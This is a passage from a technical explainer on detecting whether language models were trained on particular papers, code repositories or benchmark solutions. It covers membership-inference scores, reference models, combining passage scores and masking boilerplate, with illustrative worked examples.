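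The two kinds of collection also contained different sorts of text. The training collections included arXiv papers and GitHub code, while the later material included benchmark questions, three old books, product reviews and a system log, but no collection of new arXiv papers or new repositories. A model may have learned the general style of machine learning papers so well that a new collection of them would also score high.

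Other results from Zawalski and colleagues make this a serious concern. When they trained OLMo 7B, an open model, CoDeC's scores nearly settled after 10,000 of 477,000 steps. By then the model had completed about 2% of its training and could not yet have seen most of the documents in its training collections. Fine-tuning on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also produced high scores on MMLU questions that the model had not trained on. In both cases, CoDeC detected familiarity with a type of text, which is weaker than memorization of particular documents.

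The results are more encouraging for Qwen 2.5, whose developers deliberately trained it on the training questions of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, but removed data that overlapped heavily with the test questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 99% on the training questions and 24% on the test questions. But the 72-billion-parameter version scored only 45% and 11%, so the 60% rule would have missed its exposure to the training questions. Zawalski and colleagues found that larger models generally scored lower and suggest that these models rely less on memorization. A low score from a very large model is therefore weak evidence that it has not seen a collection.

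The similarity of the texts in a collection can also make its score misleading. Texts with little in common can score as high as 60% even if the model has never seen them, because the added text acts as noise, and a collection of near-identical texts scores low even if the model has seen it. Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same collection, including one that cannot have seen it.

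### MLE-bench's familiarity experiment

Chan and colleagues used the familiarity score to test whether GPT-4o did better on Kaggle competitions whose solutions it had seen. For each competition in MLE-bench, they used GPT-4o's base model (the model before post-training) to score the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts. Most of the posts were winners' accounts of their methods.

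According to OpenAI's instructions for the code, *Familiarity experiment*, the code samples up to 1,000 tokens by default instead of scoring every token. For each sampled token, the model receives all the preceding text and returns the most likely next tokens. The calculation uses the actual token's probability if it is among the top ten and zero otherwise. Logarithms would not work here because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The competition's familiarity is the average over its six documents.

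Chan and colleagues measured performance on a scale where 0 is the score of Kaggle's sample submission and 1 is the gold medal threshold. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance across the benchmark's 75 competitions. From this and a second experiment with rewritten task descriptions, they concluded that contamination had minimal effects on their results.

### What the missing correlation excludes

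The result is evidence against a strong, general tendency for GPT-4o to do better on competitions with high familiarity scores, but it does not rule out weak effects. With 75 competitions, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of zero runs from about −0.23 to 0.23.

Memorization could also have a substantial effect on performance even if familiarity and performance are only weakly correlated, because the familiarity score measures memorization poorly. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.3 with how much of the winning solution the model memorized, and memorization has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. If nothing else connects familiarity and performance, their correlation will be only 0.15. An auditor would need about 350 competitions for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

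The measurement is poor partly because a document's style affects its score. For example, the page for an MLE-bench contest on predicting magnetic interactions within molecules includes the line "All deadlines are at 11:59 PM UTC on the corresponding day". A model that has read other Kaggle pages can easily predict such sentences, even on a page from after its training cutoff. A post in polished English may likewise score higher than one that is mostly numbers and abbreviations, regardless of which one the model has seen. Averaging six documents weakens the signal further. If the model memorized one winning post and that post's familiarity rose from 0.55 to 0.85, the competition's average would rise by only 0.05.

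The performance measure was also noisy, because a remembered strategy cannot raise the score of a run that produces no valid submission. In the main experiment by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o made a valid submission in only 54.9% of attempts with AIDE, the best of the agent programs they tried.

Differences in difficulty could cancel out a real effect. GPT-4o won medals in 19.0% of attempts at the low-complexity competitions, 3.2% at the medium ones and 5.6% at the high ones. The following invented figures show what could happen if people wrote more about harder competitions, making them more familiar to the model.

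| Competition | Familiarity | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, less discussed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Easy, more discussed | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hard, less discussed | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Hard, more discussed | 0.70 | 0.50 |

At each level of difficulty, the more familiar competition has a performance score 0.2 higher, but the correlation across all four is zero. Difficulty could also create a spurious positive correlation. Chan and colleagues found that models struggled to win medals in competitions after 2022, which were often harder and had less time to spread across the web. An auditor who repeats the experiment should therefore compare competitions of similar difficulty, type and date, and could replace the familiarity score with a reference ratio for the winners' posts alone.

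Even a precise result for GPT-4o would not apply to later models, which may have been trained on more of the solutions and are better able to use what they have memorized. An agent that cannot get one network to run gains little from having memorized that the winner trained a large group of them. An effect too small to see in GPT-4o could be much larger in a more capable agent.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say their experiments do not rule out subtler effects, that reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect, and that they can make no guarantees about future models. They suggest adding new competitions regularly. In later conference slides, they wrote that they had not been able to show effects of contamination but still considered it "a worry".

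### Choices that affect the score

The auditor first has to decide which tokens to score. The first few tokens get low probabilities in any document because they have almost no context, so Zawalski and colleagues leave out the first ten. The auditor can keep references and licence headers in the text as context but exclude their tokens from the average. Scoring prose, code and numbers separately is useful because the numbers may provide most of the evidence about a particular paper but are usually a small share of its tokens.

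Scoring every token is best when possible. If each token needs a separate request, a random sample of tokens is a reasonable way to estimate an average score. With 1,000 sampled tokens, the standard error of a familiarity score is at most 0.016, so a difference of 0.01 between two posts could be sampling error.

An auditor has to split any document longer than the model's context window. If the pieces don't overlap, the tokens at the start of each later piece lose their context, and the model gives them lower probabilities than it should. Overlapping windows avoid this. For a paper of 10,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, the auditor scores the whole first window, then moves forward 2,048 tokens at a time and scores only the new tokens. Four windows cover the paper, and every token after the first window has at least 2,048 tokens of context.

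Many current models can take a whole paper at once, but a paper repeats its own terms and notation, so later tokens become easier to predict whether or not the model trained on it. Documents' scores are therefore comparable only if the auditor gives the model similar amounts of context for each. For CoDeC, Zawalski and colleagues cut long texts into 600-character pieces and treat the pieces as a collection.

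With Min-K%, the auditor must also choose whether to select the least likely tokens from the whole document or from each window. A badly converted table that contains most of the unlikely tokens can dominate a selection from the whole document. Selecting from each window limits the table's influence.

Models divide text into tokens differently, which can distort comparisons of their perplexities. A model that splits a long word into five tokens may give the last four high probabilities, which lowers its perplexity per token. To calculate a reference ratio between models with different tokenizers, the auditor should divide each total log-probability by the number of characters before calculating the perplexities.

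The most useful record is the complete list of tokens with their log-probabilities, because the auditor can use it to compute most of these scores later without rerunning the model. Min-K%++ also needs μₜ and σₜ for each position. The record should include the exact text, the model version, whether the model was base or post-trained, the window settings, any excluded tokens and how the auditor handled any probabilities the service did not return. For ReCaLL and CoDeC, it should also include the added texts and the separator between them and the document, because formatting alone can change the result. Zawalski and colleagues found that extra labels or altered spacing lowered CoDeC scores even for training data.

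## From short passages to whole papers, repositories and collections

Scores from token probabilities are weak evidence about a single short passage. Auditors usually want to assess something larger, such as a paper, a code repository or all the winning write-ups behind a benchmark. Combining many weak scores can produce strong evidence, but only if each score contains some information and their errors are mostly unrelated.

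### Accuracy on single passages

The most careful measurements come from the OLMo-Detect benchmark by Shi and colleagues. They took non-members from the same sources as OLMo 2's training data, either from held-out files or from material the developers had not selected. For code, the developers had dropped files in which one word made up more than 30% of the text, so Shi and colleagues chose members and non-members close to that limit. A search program then swapped members in and out until they matched the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, date. A classifier given the texts but no access to the model scored within 0.02 of chance on every kind of material.

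The zlib score had the highest average AUC, 0.68, across all materials and four model sizes. A method trained on labelled members and non-members of the same material also reached 0.68, but fell to 0.61 when its labelled examples came from other materials. The table gives average results for the eight methods with an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

| Material | AUC | Average copies of each member in the training data |
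|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Python files | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| General web pages | 0.62 | 9.0 |
| Java files | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| MATH problems, used in post-training | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K problems | 0.88 | 6.0 |

The gap between Java and Python may be due to chance, because the Java test used only 50 member and 50 non-member files, which gives one method's AUC a standard error of about 0.06. The test on academic papers used about 240 texts in each group, but these texts averaged only 800 tokens, far less than a full paper.

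The training stage makes little difference to detection once curated mathematics problems are excluded. Without them, the same eight methods averaged an AUC of 0.57 on pretraining data, 0.61 on data from mid-training, a shorter stage before post-training that uses selected material, and 0.55 on post-training data. With them, the averages were 0.58, 0.75 and 0.65, because the later stages contain sets of these problems, which are much easier to detect than anything else. The number of copies does not explain why they are easier to detect, since general web pages had more copies and much lower scores. A Kaggle winner's post has more in common with a forum answer than with a GSM8K problem, so the AUC for such posts will probably be nearer 0.6 than 0.9.

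Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. Every method's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven materials they tested, and the direction was hard to predict. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC for perplexity rose by 0.29 while the AUC for the zlib score fell by 0.31. An auditor with badly matched comparison documents therefore cannot correct for the mismatch by assuming the AUC is too high.

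The 0.50 for academic papers comes from peS2o, because the overlap filter removed every candidate from arXiv. Testing full arXiv papers requires either a different overlap rule or an experiment that adds new papers to the training data.

### The limits of stronger attacks

These low scores could mean that the methods are crude or that training leaves little trace of a single passage. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested these explanations with LiRA, an attack that needs far more compute than most audits have. LiRA trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so about half of the models train on each text. It then compares the audited model's score for the text with the scores from models that trained on it and from models that did not, to see which it more closely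 resembles.

Hayes and colleagues first trained models once on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best amount of data for a model's size. Attacks on these models, each using 128 reference models, all had an AUC below 0.7. The highest was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, while a model with a billion gave 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2%. The AUC reached 0.753 for a model with 140 million parameters that went once through about a million texts, instead of the roughly seven million that the standard estimate recommends. Repeating data also raised the AUC. A small model that went once through its whole dataset gave 0.620, and one that went twice through half of it gave 0.744, although both processed the same number of tokens.

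LiRA's results for individual texts were also unstable. For many texts in the training data, the chance that LiRA would identify them was close to 50% and varied considerably between training runs. LiRA could therefore give opposite results for the same paper when applied to two models trained on the same data in a different order.

Even correctly identifying a text as training data was not evidence that the model had memorized it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the most easily extracted of these would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens.

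The 0.7 limit applies to small models trained once on the standard amount of web text, and larger models may be easier to audit. In OLMo-Detect, the better methods that need no labelled examples averaged an AUC of 0.61 on the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.68 on the 13-billion-parameter model, but rose only to 0.69 at 32 billion.

Better scoring rules may also exist. Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026), in *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, had language-model agents invent and test up to 100 rules for each model and dataset. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the best rule reached an AUC of 0.730 on arXiv passages, compared with 0.547 for an existing method, and 0.750 on GitHub passages, compared with 0.664. But the benchmark does not explicitly match members with non-members, so a rule tailored to one dataset can exploit any difference between the two groups. These results need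 repeating on matched documents.

### Combining passage scores

To score a long document, the auditor divides it into passages of equal length, scores each one and averages the results. The auditor scores comparison documents the same way to set the threshold. The threshold should be based on whole-document averages rather than individual passage scores, because passages from the same document tend to score high or low together.

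A simple model shows how much averaging can help. Assume that the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves of equal width. If one passage gives an AUC of A, then m passages give

combined AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) × √k), where k = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the scores of passages from the same document rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to membership, and k is the number of independent passages that would give the same amount of evidence.

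For example, the AUC for Python files in OLMo-Detect is 0.59, and Φ⁻¹(0.59) is about 0.23. With 100 independent passages, k is 100, so the auditor multiplies 0.23 by √100, or 10, and gets a combined AUC of Φ(2.3), or about 0.99. If the scores have a correlation of only 0.05, k falls to 17 and the combined AUC falls to 0.82.

| Passages | AUC 0.59, independent | AUC 0.59, correlation 0.05 | AUC 0.50 |
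|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.05, k cannot exceed 20, so adding more text cannot raise the AUC above 0.85. If the single-passage AUC is 0.50, averaging does not help, because members and non-members have the same average score.

Averaging passage scores works well when training has raised every passage's score slightly, but it can hide a single memorized passage. Suppose a paper has 100 independent passages and the model has memorized only one, which scores four standard deviations above normal. The average separates such papers from non-members with an AUC of 0.61, while the highest passage score gives an AUC above 0.9. Both the average and the highest score are worth keeping. A licence or a famous quotation can also produce one very high score, so the auditor should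 read the passage before drawing a conclusion.

### One whole paper

The first results for whole documents looked better than later work supported. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, collected token probabilities from OpenLLaMA, an open model with known training data, and adjusted them for how common each token was. They summarized the adjusted values for each document and trained a classifier on the summaries. Its AUC was 0.856 for books and 0.678 for arXiv papers. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the classifier found 64.4% of the member books and 19.5% of the member papers.

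The non-members, however, were documents that appeared after the training data was collected. Meeus and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying that differences between the two groups, rather than memorization, might explain the high scores. Consistent with this explanation, the AUC was almost the same for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, although larger models usually memorize more.

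Randomly choosing which documents to train on avoids the problem. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and how well an earlier version of the model predicted them, then added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The model from the developers' original run, trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents, served as an almost ideal reference model.

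Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so exposure had a clear effect. But the gains varied so much between documents that they rarely showed whether the model had seen a particular one. With the ideal reference, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 over all materials and 0.718 for arXiv papers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 5.5% of the arXiv papers, and a version that also allowed for the noise in each paper's score found 12.5%.

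Scoring more of the paper did not solve this problem. On arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 for the first 16 tokens to 0.726 for the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added only 0.003. Random variation between tokens accounted for 9% of the variation in the results for arXiv papers, and most of the rest came from differences between whole papers. This is the limit that correlated passages produce in the formula above. Once an auditor has scored several thousand tokens, finding better comparison papers is probably more useful than scoring the remaining pages.

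Without a reference model, the scores were almost useless. The best reached an AUC of 0.566, and the zlib score reached only 0.517. In OLMo-Detect, the zlib score averaged 0.57 on pretraining data for a model of the same size. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Banaei and colleagues matched their documents for predictability, so the slightly higher score in OLMo-Detect may partly come from members being easier to predict than non-members.

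Posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, are easier to identify than arXiv papers. The AUC for these posts was 0.962, and the reference ratio found 52% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Kaggle discussion posts may be similarly detectable, but only with an equally good reference model and non-members from the same site.

Repeated exposure also makes a paper easier to identify. The reference ratio identified 6% of arXiv papers that appeared once in the training data, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough, since each group had only about 100 pairs and one or two non-members determined the threshold. Still, they suggest that an audit is more likely to detect a famous paper that many sites have copied than an obscure one.

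The auditor also needs to score the version of the text that the model trained on. When the model had trained on a paper's LaTeX source, scoring text extracted from the PDF captured only about 35% of the effect (95% confidence interval: 10% to 53%). If the auditor doesn't know which version was used, it makes sense to score both, each against comparison papers in the same form.

### A collection of documents

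A test of a whole collection can show that a model was trained on winners' posts from old Kaggle competitions without showing whether any particular post was among them. This may be enough to cast doubt on a benchmark score, but it can't explain the model's medal in a single competition such as APTOS.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general procedure for such tests. The owner of a collection supplies the suspect documents and a second, never-published set from the same source. A trusted third party with access to token probabilities calculates several membership scores for each text and learns how to weight them. A statistical test then shows whether the suspect documents score higher on average than the unpublished ones.

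Finding the second set is the hard part. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* points out that the source of a collection may no longer be available to draw more documents from. A research group might have unpublished drafts, and a Kaggle competitor might have private notebooks, but people often publish their best work, so the two sets could differ in quality even if the model had seen neither.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this procedure at different scales, using Pythia models and the Pile, an open corpus with separate training and held-out sections. They combined ten scores for each passage and compared the results with those of known non-members. On arXiv papers, the AUC for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was 0.501 for sentences, 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers. On GitHub code, it was 0.497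 even for collections of 500 files, because the passage scores were no better than chance. Puerto and colleagues concluded that combining scores helps only when the AUC for passages is above about 0.51.

The 0.943 for arXiv is less reliable than it looks because Puerto and colleagues had only 4,800 held-out papers, from which they drew 1,000 overlapping collections. If these non-members happened to differ from the members, the difference would recur in every collection and count as evidence of membership. Such tests can also be unstable. On Hacker News, a discussion site, the average AUC was 0.709, with a standard deviation of 0.34 across five repetitions.

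Banaei and colleagues provide stronger evidence that collections are easier to test than single documents. With their ideal reference, averaging the scores of 10 documents raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.949, and averaging 20 raised it to 0.990. The formula for independent scores predicts 0.99 with only 10 documents. The AUC may have risen more slowly than predicted because the scores are not normally distributed.

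They also calculated how many matched pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If d is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, then

number of pairs ≈ (2.49 / d)²

With the ideal reference, d was 0.71, which gives 13 pairs. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the reference model.

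| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, identical except for the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Published version from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |

An outside auditor is likely to have something like only the last of these, and many developers do not publish even an earlier version. Without any reference, the zlib score has an AUC of 0.517, and the formula for combined scores implies that raising it to 0.95 would take about 1,500 independent documents. A very small difference between the suspect documents and the comparison documents would then outweigh the effect of exposure.

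Adding documents cannot remove such a difference. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the new training data contained many arXiv papers, which also made unseen arXiv papers more probable to the model. These unseen papers gained an average of 0.042 in log-probability per token, almost twice the 0.023 gained from training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would have made this error even more likely.

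An auditor of winning Kaggle posts could pair each suspect post with one of similar length, subject and standard from a competition that the model cannot have seen. This is better than comparing the group with general web text. The auditor should also choose the suspect posts before looking at any scores, since selecting the 13 most familiar posts from a larger group would create a difference by itself.

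### A code repository

A model may have trained on only some of a repository's files. The OLMo 2 developers filtered whole repositories by GitHub stars but applied their limit on repeated words to individual files. Deduplication can also remove some of a repository's files and leave others in the training data. The file is therefore usually the best unit to score, and the auditor can report both the number of files that seem familiar and an average score for the repository.

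Averaging scores across files works less well if the model trained on only some of them. With 100 independent files and an AUC of 0.59 for each, the combined AUC is 0.99 if the model trained on all of them, but about 0.87 if it trained on half. Many competition repositories have far fewer than 100 files. With 20 files, all in the training data, the combined AUC is 0.85 if the files are independent, 0.77 if their scores have a correlation of 0.05, and 0.68 if the correlation is 0.2. Correlations are likely to be substantial in practice, because files in one repository share an author, a coding style and function names.

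Research on membership inference for code has mostly concerned individual samples. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) describes an attack that uses a surrogate, a stand-in model with known training data. The attacker trains a classifier on the surrogate's outputs to distinguish code the surrogate was trained on from code it was not. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) objects that such attacks assume knowledge of the audited model's design and training data that a code owner would not have. An auditor of a commercial model would lack it too. A surrogate whose design or training data differs from the audited model's may also produce different signs of exposure.

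Results for whole collections of code depend heavily on how the model was trained. Puerto and colleagues' AUC of 0.497 for GitHub came from ordinary pretraining. When they trained the smaller, 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model further on a set of GitHub files for four epochs, the AUC for collections of 500 files rose to 0.885. A detector that fails to find a repository in pretraining data may therefore still detect it in a developer's later fine-tuning data.

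Forks make it hard to tell which repository a model trained on. If a winner's `train.py` is identical in 30 forks, a high score is evidence that the model trained on the file's content, but not on any particular copy. This doesn't matter for most audits, because any copy could have exposed the model to the solution. But the auditor should count the 30 copies as one file, since they add no independent evidence, and exclude them from the comparison documents. The same applies to files copied from public libraries or from another competitor's notebook. This may leave only a few files, but those can connect the model to this particular solution.

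The current version of a file may differ from the one that was public when the developer collected the training data. An auditor can use the commit history, which records every saved change to a repository, to recover the last version from before the training cutoff and score it along with the version from the end of the competition. Commits can also be training data themselves. Shi and colleagues list Git commits and GitHub issues among the largest parts of the StarCoder collection, the source of OLMo 2's code. A final setting that the winner later deleted from the code could therefore remain in the training data as part of a commit.

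Comparison files that the same author added after the cutoff share the style of the older files, but they often reuse earlier functions and names. A model that trained on the old code will therefore also predict the new code more easily, which would reduce the difference between the two groups and could hide real exposure. New files from unrelated repositories avoid this problem but match the author's style less closely. An auditor can use both kinds, and should be cautious if they lead to different conclusions.

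## Ruling out text that any model could predict

Much of a typical notebook or paper is boilerplate, text or code so conventional that a model can predict it without having seen the document. Boilerplate is the main source of false positives in memorization audits because it raises a document's average token probability and can lead a model to continue a passage exactly as the author did.

### Which lines could be evidence

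The lines below come from an invented notebook for the APTOS retina competition. Its network predicts each eye's grade as a decimal number, and four cut-offs turn that number into a whole grade from 0 to 4.

| Line | Could it be evidence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `import pandas as pd` | No | Most data science notebooks contain it |
| `df = pd.read_csv('../input/aptos2019-blindness-detection/train.csv')` | Only of the competition | Every entrant needed the same file |
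| `skf = StratifiedKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=42)` | No | These are habitual settings for cross-validation |
| `for fold, (tr, va) in enumerate(skf.split(df, df.diagnosis)):` | No | It follows from the line above |
| `start = [0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5]` | No | Ordinary rounding gives these cut-offs |
| `best = [0.537, 1.472, 2.618, 3.284]` | Yes | The author tuned them to one network's output |
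| `def fade_rim(img, r=0.83):` | Yes | Both the name and the number are unusual |
| `sub.to_csv('submission.csv', index=False)` | No | Kaggle notebooks usually end this way |

The tuned cut-offs are the best evidence here. If the last two digits of each are arbitrary, a model has one chance in 100 million of guessing all four. A model that gives all four correctly has almost certainly seen them, though perhaps in a fork of the notebook rather than the original.

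Papers contain a similar mixture. The next examples, also invented, include a description of Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights during training.

| Passage | Could it be evidence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Deep neural networks have achieved remarkable success in many domains" | No | It is a stock opening for related work |
| "We use Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999" | No | These are the usual defaults |
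| mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ | No | Many papers print this part of Adam's definition |
| "a learning rate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 1,150 warm-up steps" | Yes | The authors chose unusual values |
| "Without the gate, accuracy falls from 71.38 to 69.94" | Yes | Only the experiment could supply the numbers |

Correctly predicting a rare name or number is evidence of memorization only where it first appears. After that, the model can copy it from the earlier text, so a function name that occurs 30 times in a notebook gives the auditor one useful observation.

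Long matches can still be boilerplate. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) counts code as memorized if the training data and the model's output share more than six identical lines, and many licence headers are longer than that. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), licences were prominent among the snippets that researchers extracted from code models, probably because so many repositories include them. But the models also reproduced documentation, data structures and unique pieces of code, so not all the matches were boilerplate.

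### Leaving predictable tokens out of the score

The simplest remedy is to mask predictable tokens by leaving them out of the score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for Python in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, using a method called SynPrune. They drew up 47 rules from Python's reference manual. Each rule pairs a condition with a token that must, or very probably will, follow it. For example, an opening bracket needs a closing one, and an `if` condition needs a colon. The rules removed 38.4% of the tokens in their test.

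With equal numbers of members and non-members, SynPrune's AUC averaged about 0.60 across four open models, compared with 0.40 for perplexity. This difference may overstate the improvement, because an AUC of 0.40 means that perplexity usually rated the non-members as more familiar than the members. Something other than exposure must have separated the groups. The members averaged 14 lines and came from a dataset released in 2021, while the non-members averaged 25 lines and came from popular repositories created after 1 January 2024.

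Reversing the perplexity score, so that less probable code counts as more likely to be a member, would also have given an AUC of 0.60. The formula printed in the paper reverses the score this way, because it flags a function when the average of −log p is high. If the experiments used that formula, masking syntax may have contributed nothing. Masking syntax is still a sensible idea, but this test is poor evidence that it works.

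Syntax rules also leave most of a notebook's boilerplate in place, because Python doesn't require anyone to call pandas `pd` or to choose five folds. An auditor can search a large collection of notebooks for each line and mask the common lines, or mask tokens that a different model predicts easily. The audited model's own probabilities are unsuitable for this because it would also predict memorized constants easily, so the mask would remove the evidence of memorization.

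A stricter remedy is to score only rare identifiers and constants. The auditor lists the names, strings and numbers in the notebook, searches public code for each one, and keeps those that appear only in that notebook and its copies. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* offers some support for this approach. It found that code models consistently favour the most frequent tokens, and suggests this may be one reason membership inference worked poorly on StarCoder.

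Ruling out predictable text may leave only a few dozen tokens. One garbled number can then dominate their average, so it helps to read the individual probabilities as well. Some rare names are easy to guess. A function called `retina_grade_to_label` might have no matches in public code, yet a model could work out the name from the task.

### Comparison documents

An auditor can estimate how much a model can guess by testing it on comparison documents, which resemble the suspect documents in date, style and subject but were not in the training data. If the model predicts rare tokens equally well in both sets, its score on the suspect documents is not evidence that it was trained on them.

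In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a simpler control for hospital radiology reports, which follow templates much as notebooks do. They cut each report in the middle of its findings, asked models to continue it, and compared the continuation with the real ending and with a random report from the same collection. For GPT-5.5, the longest matching run averaged 3.2 tokens with the real ending and 1.3 with the random report. The rate of exact ten-token matches was 6.3% with the real ending and zero with the random report.

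The longest matching run in any model's output was twelve tokens, which the researchers considered compatible with a standard template. A random report is also a weak control because it shares the template but describes another patient. A continuation that merely suits the first half of the report will therefore match the real ending better than it matches the random report. A report on the same kind of scan with similar findings would be a better control. For a Kaggle notebook, the equivalent is another notebook that uses the same kind of data, network and validation.

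### Counterfactual memorization and reference models

The ideal comparison is with the same model trained without the document. Counterfactual memorization is the difference that the document makes:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The score can be the log-probability of a passage given the text before it. Suppose models trained on the APTOS notebook give its submission line a log-probability of −0.05, and models trained without the notebook give it −0.06. The difference is 0.01, so the line is boilerplate. A model that has to guess the arbitrary digits of the tuned cut-offs gives them a log-probability of about −18.4. If models trained on the notebook give them −2, the difference is 16.4.

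Measuring directly how well a model would predict a text it had not been trained on requires new training runs. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) measured this for 50 short texts by training a separate model without each one. This was feasible because the models had only 124 million parameters. Nobody will retrain a leading commercial model to audit one notebook. Even if a developer did, it would have to remove the original notebook and every fork and quotation of it from the training data.

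If no separate reference model is available, an earlier checkpoint (saved version) of the same model can be used instead. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) compared OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after mid-training. The later checkpoint reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word, but the earlier one already reproduced 1.2%. Without the earlier checkpoint, an auditor might have attributed the whole 1.6% to mid-training.

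The researchers acknowledge that their reference models are imperfect. The later checkpoint had trained on much more than the functions under study, so it may simply have become better at programming in general. One of their code collections was also in the pretraining data, so for that collection the comparison could detect only memorization from further exposure.

An older model from another developer is easier to obtain but may be too different from the audited model. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of membership inference research, used Llama 2 as a reference for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The reference ratio's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 on six kinds of text. Llama 2 may itself have been trained on much of that text. The auditor can avoid this by choosing a model whose training cutoff predates the document, but for a 2019 notebook that leaves models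 such as GPT-2, which are too weak at programming to be useful.

Tiwari and colleagues propose a test that needs no second model. It compares the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after unrelated openings from the training data:

ratio = P(continuation | its own opening) / average P(continuation | unrelated opening)

A stricter test counts a continuation as memorized only if it is probable after its own opening and much less probable after other openings. "John Doe" may be a probable ending for "The murder was committed by", but it is a common placeholder name and so is also probable in other contexts. The usual test checks only the probability after the text's own opening. Of the texts it would count as memorized by the largest OPT and Llama models, 55% to 90% failed the stricter test. About 40% of texts in a dataset chosen because each occurs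 only once in the training data also failed.

In the experiment with 50 texts, the logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. The continuations were all names of people, places and things. The test is less suitable for notebooks, because unrelated openings don't reveal text that is common only in a particular context. For example, `index=False)` might have a probability of 0.9 after the notebook's call to `to_csv` and 0.00001 after random web text. The ratio would be 90,000, although the same continuation would appear in almost any notebook. If the auditor instead used openings from other notebooks, cut at the same call, the average probability might be 0.88 and the ratio only 1.02.

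### One notebook before and after correction

The remedies work best together. Suppose the APTOS notebook has 900 boilerplate tokens and 100 distinctive ones. The auditor compares it with 20 unseen notebooks of the same length, which average 700 boilerplate tokens and 300 distinctive ones. The audited model gives boilerplate an average log-probability of −0.1 in both the APTOS notebook and the unseen ones. It gives distinctive tokens an average of −2.5 in the APTOS notebook and −3.0 in the others, while a reference model gives them −2.9 and −3.3.

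| Score | Suspect notebook | Comparison notebooks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | −0.34 | −0.97 | 0.63 |
| Distinctive tokens only | −2.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Distinctive tokens, minus the reference model's score | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Before correction, the suspect notebook scores as far more familiar than the comparison notebooks, largely because it contains more boilerplate. Subtracting the reference model's score removes most of the remaining difference, because the suspect notebook's distinctive tokens were also easier for that model to predict. If the comparison notebooks' scores after this subtraction have a standard deviation of 0.25, a difference of 0.1 is no evidence of exposure.

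The comparison notebooks are still necessary after this subtraction because they gained 0.3 even though the audited model had never seen them. Unseen arXiv papers similarly became more probable in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues.

If the audited model has also memorized ten of the distinctive tokens, raising the log-probability of each by 5, the score for the whole notebook rises by only 0.05, but the score for the distinctive tokens rises by 0.5. The final difference becomes 0.6, more than twice the standard deviation. Masking therefore makes real memorization easier to detect as well as reducing false positives.

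### Differences in date and vocabulary

The auditor's comparison documents are often papers or notebooks from after the training cutoff. These may differ from older documents in ways that affect their scores, a problem called date shift.
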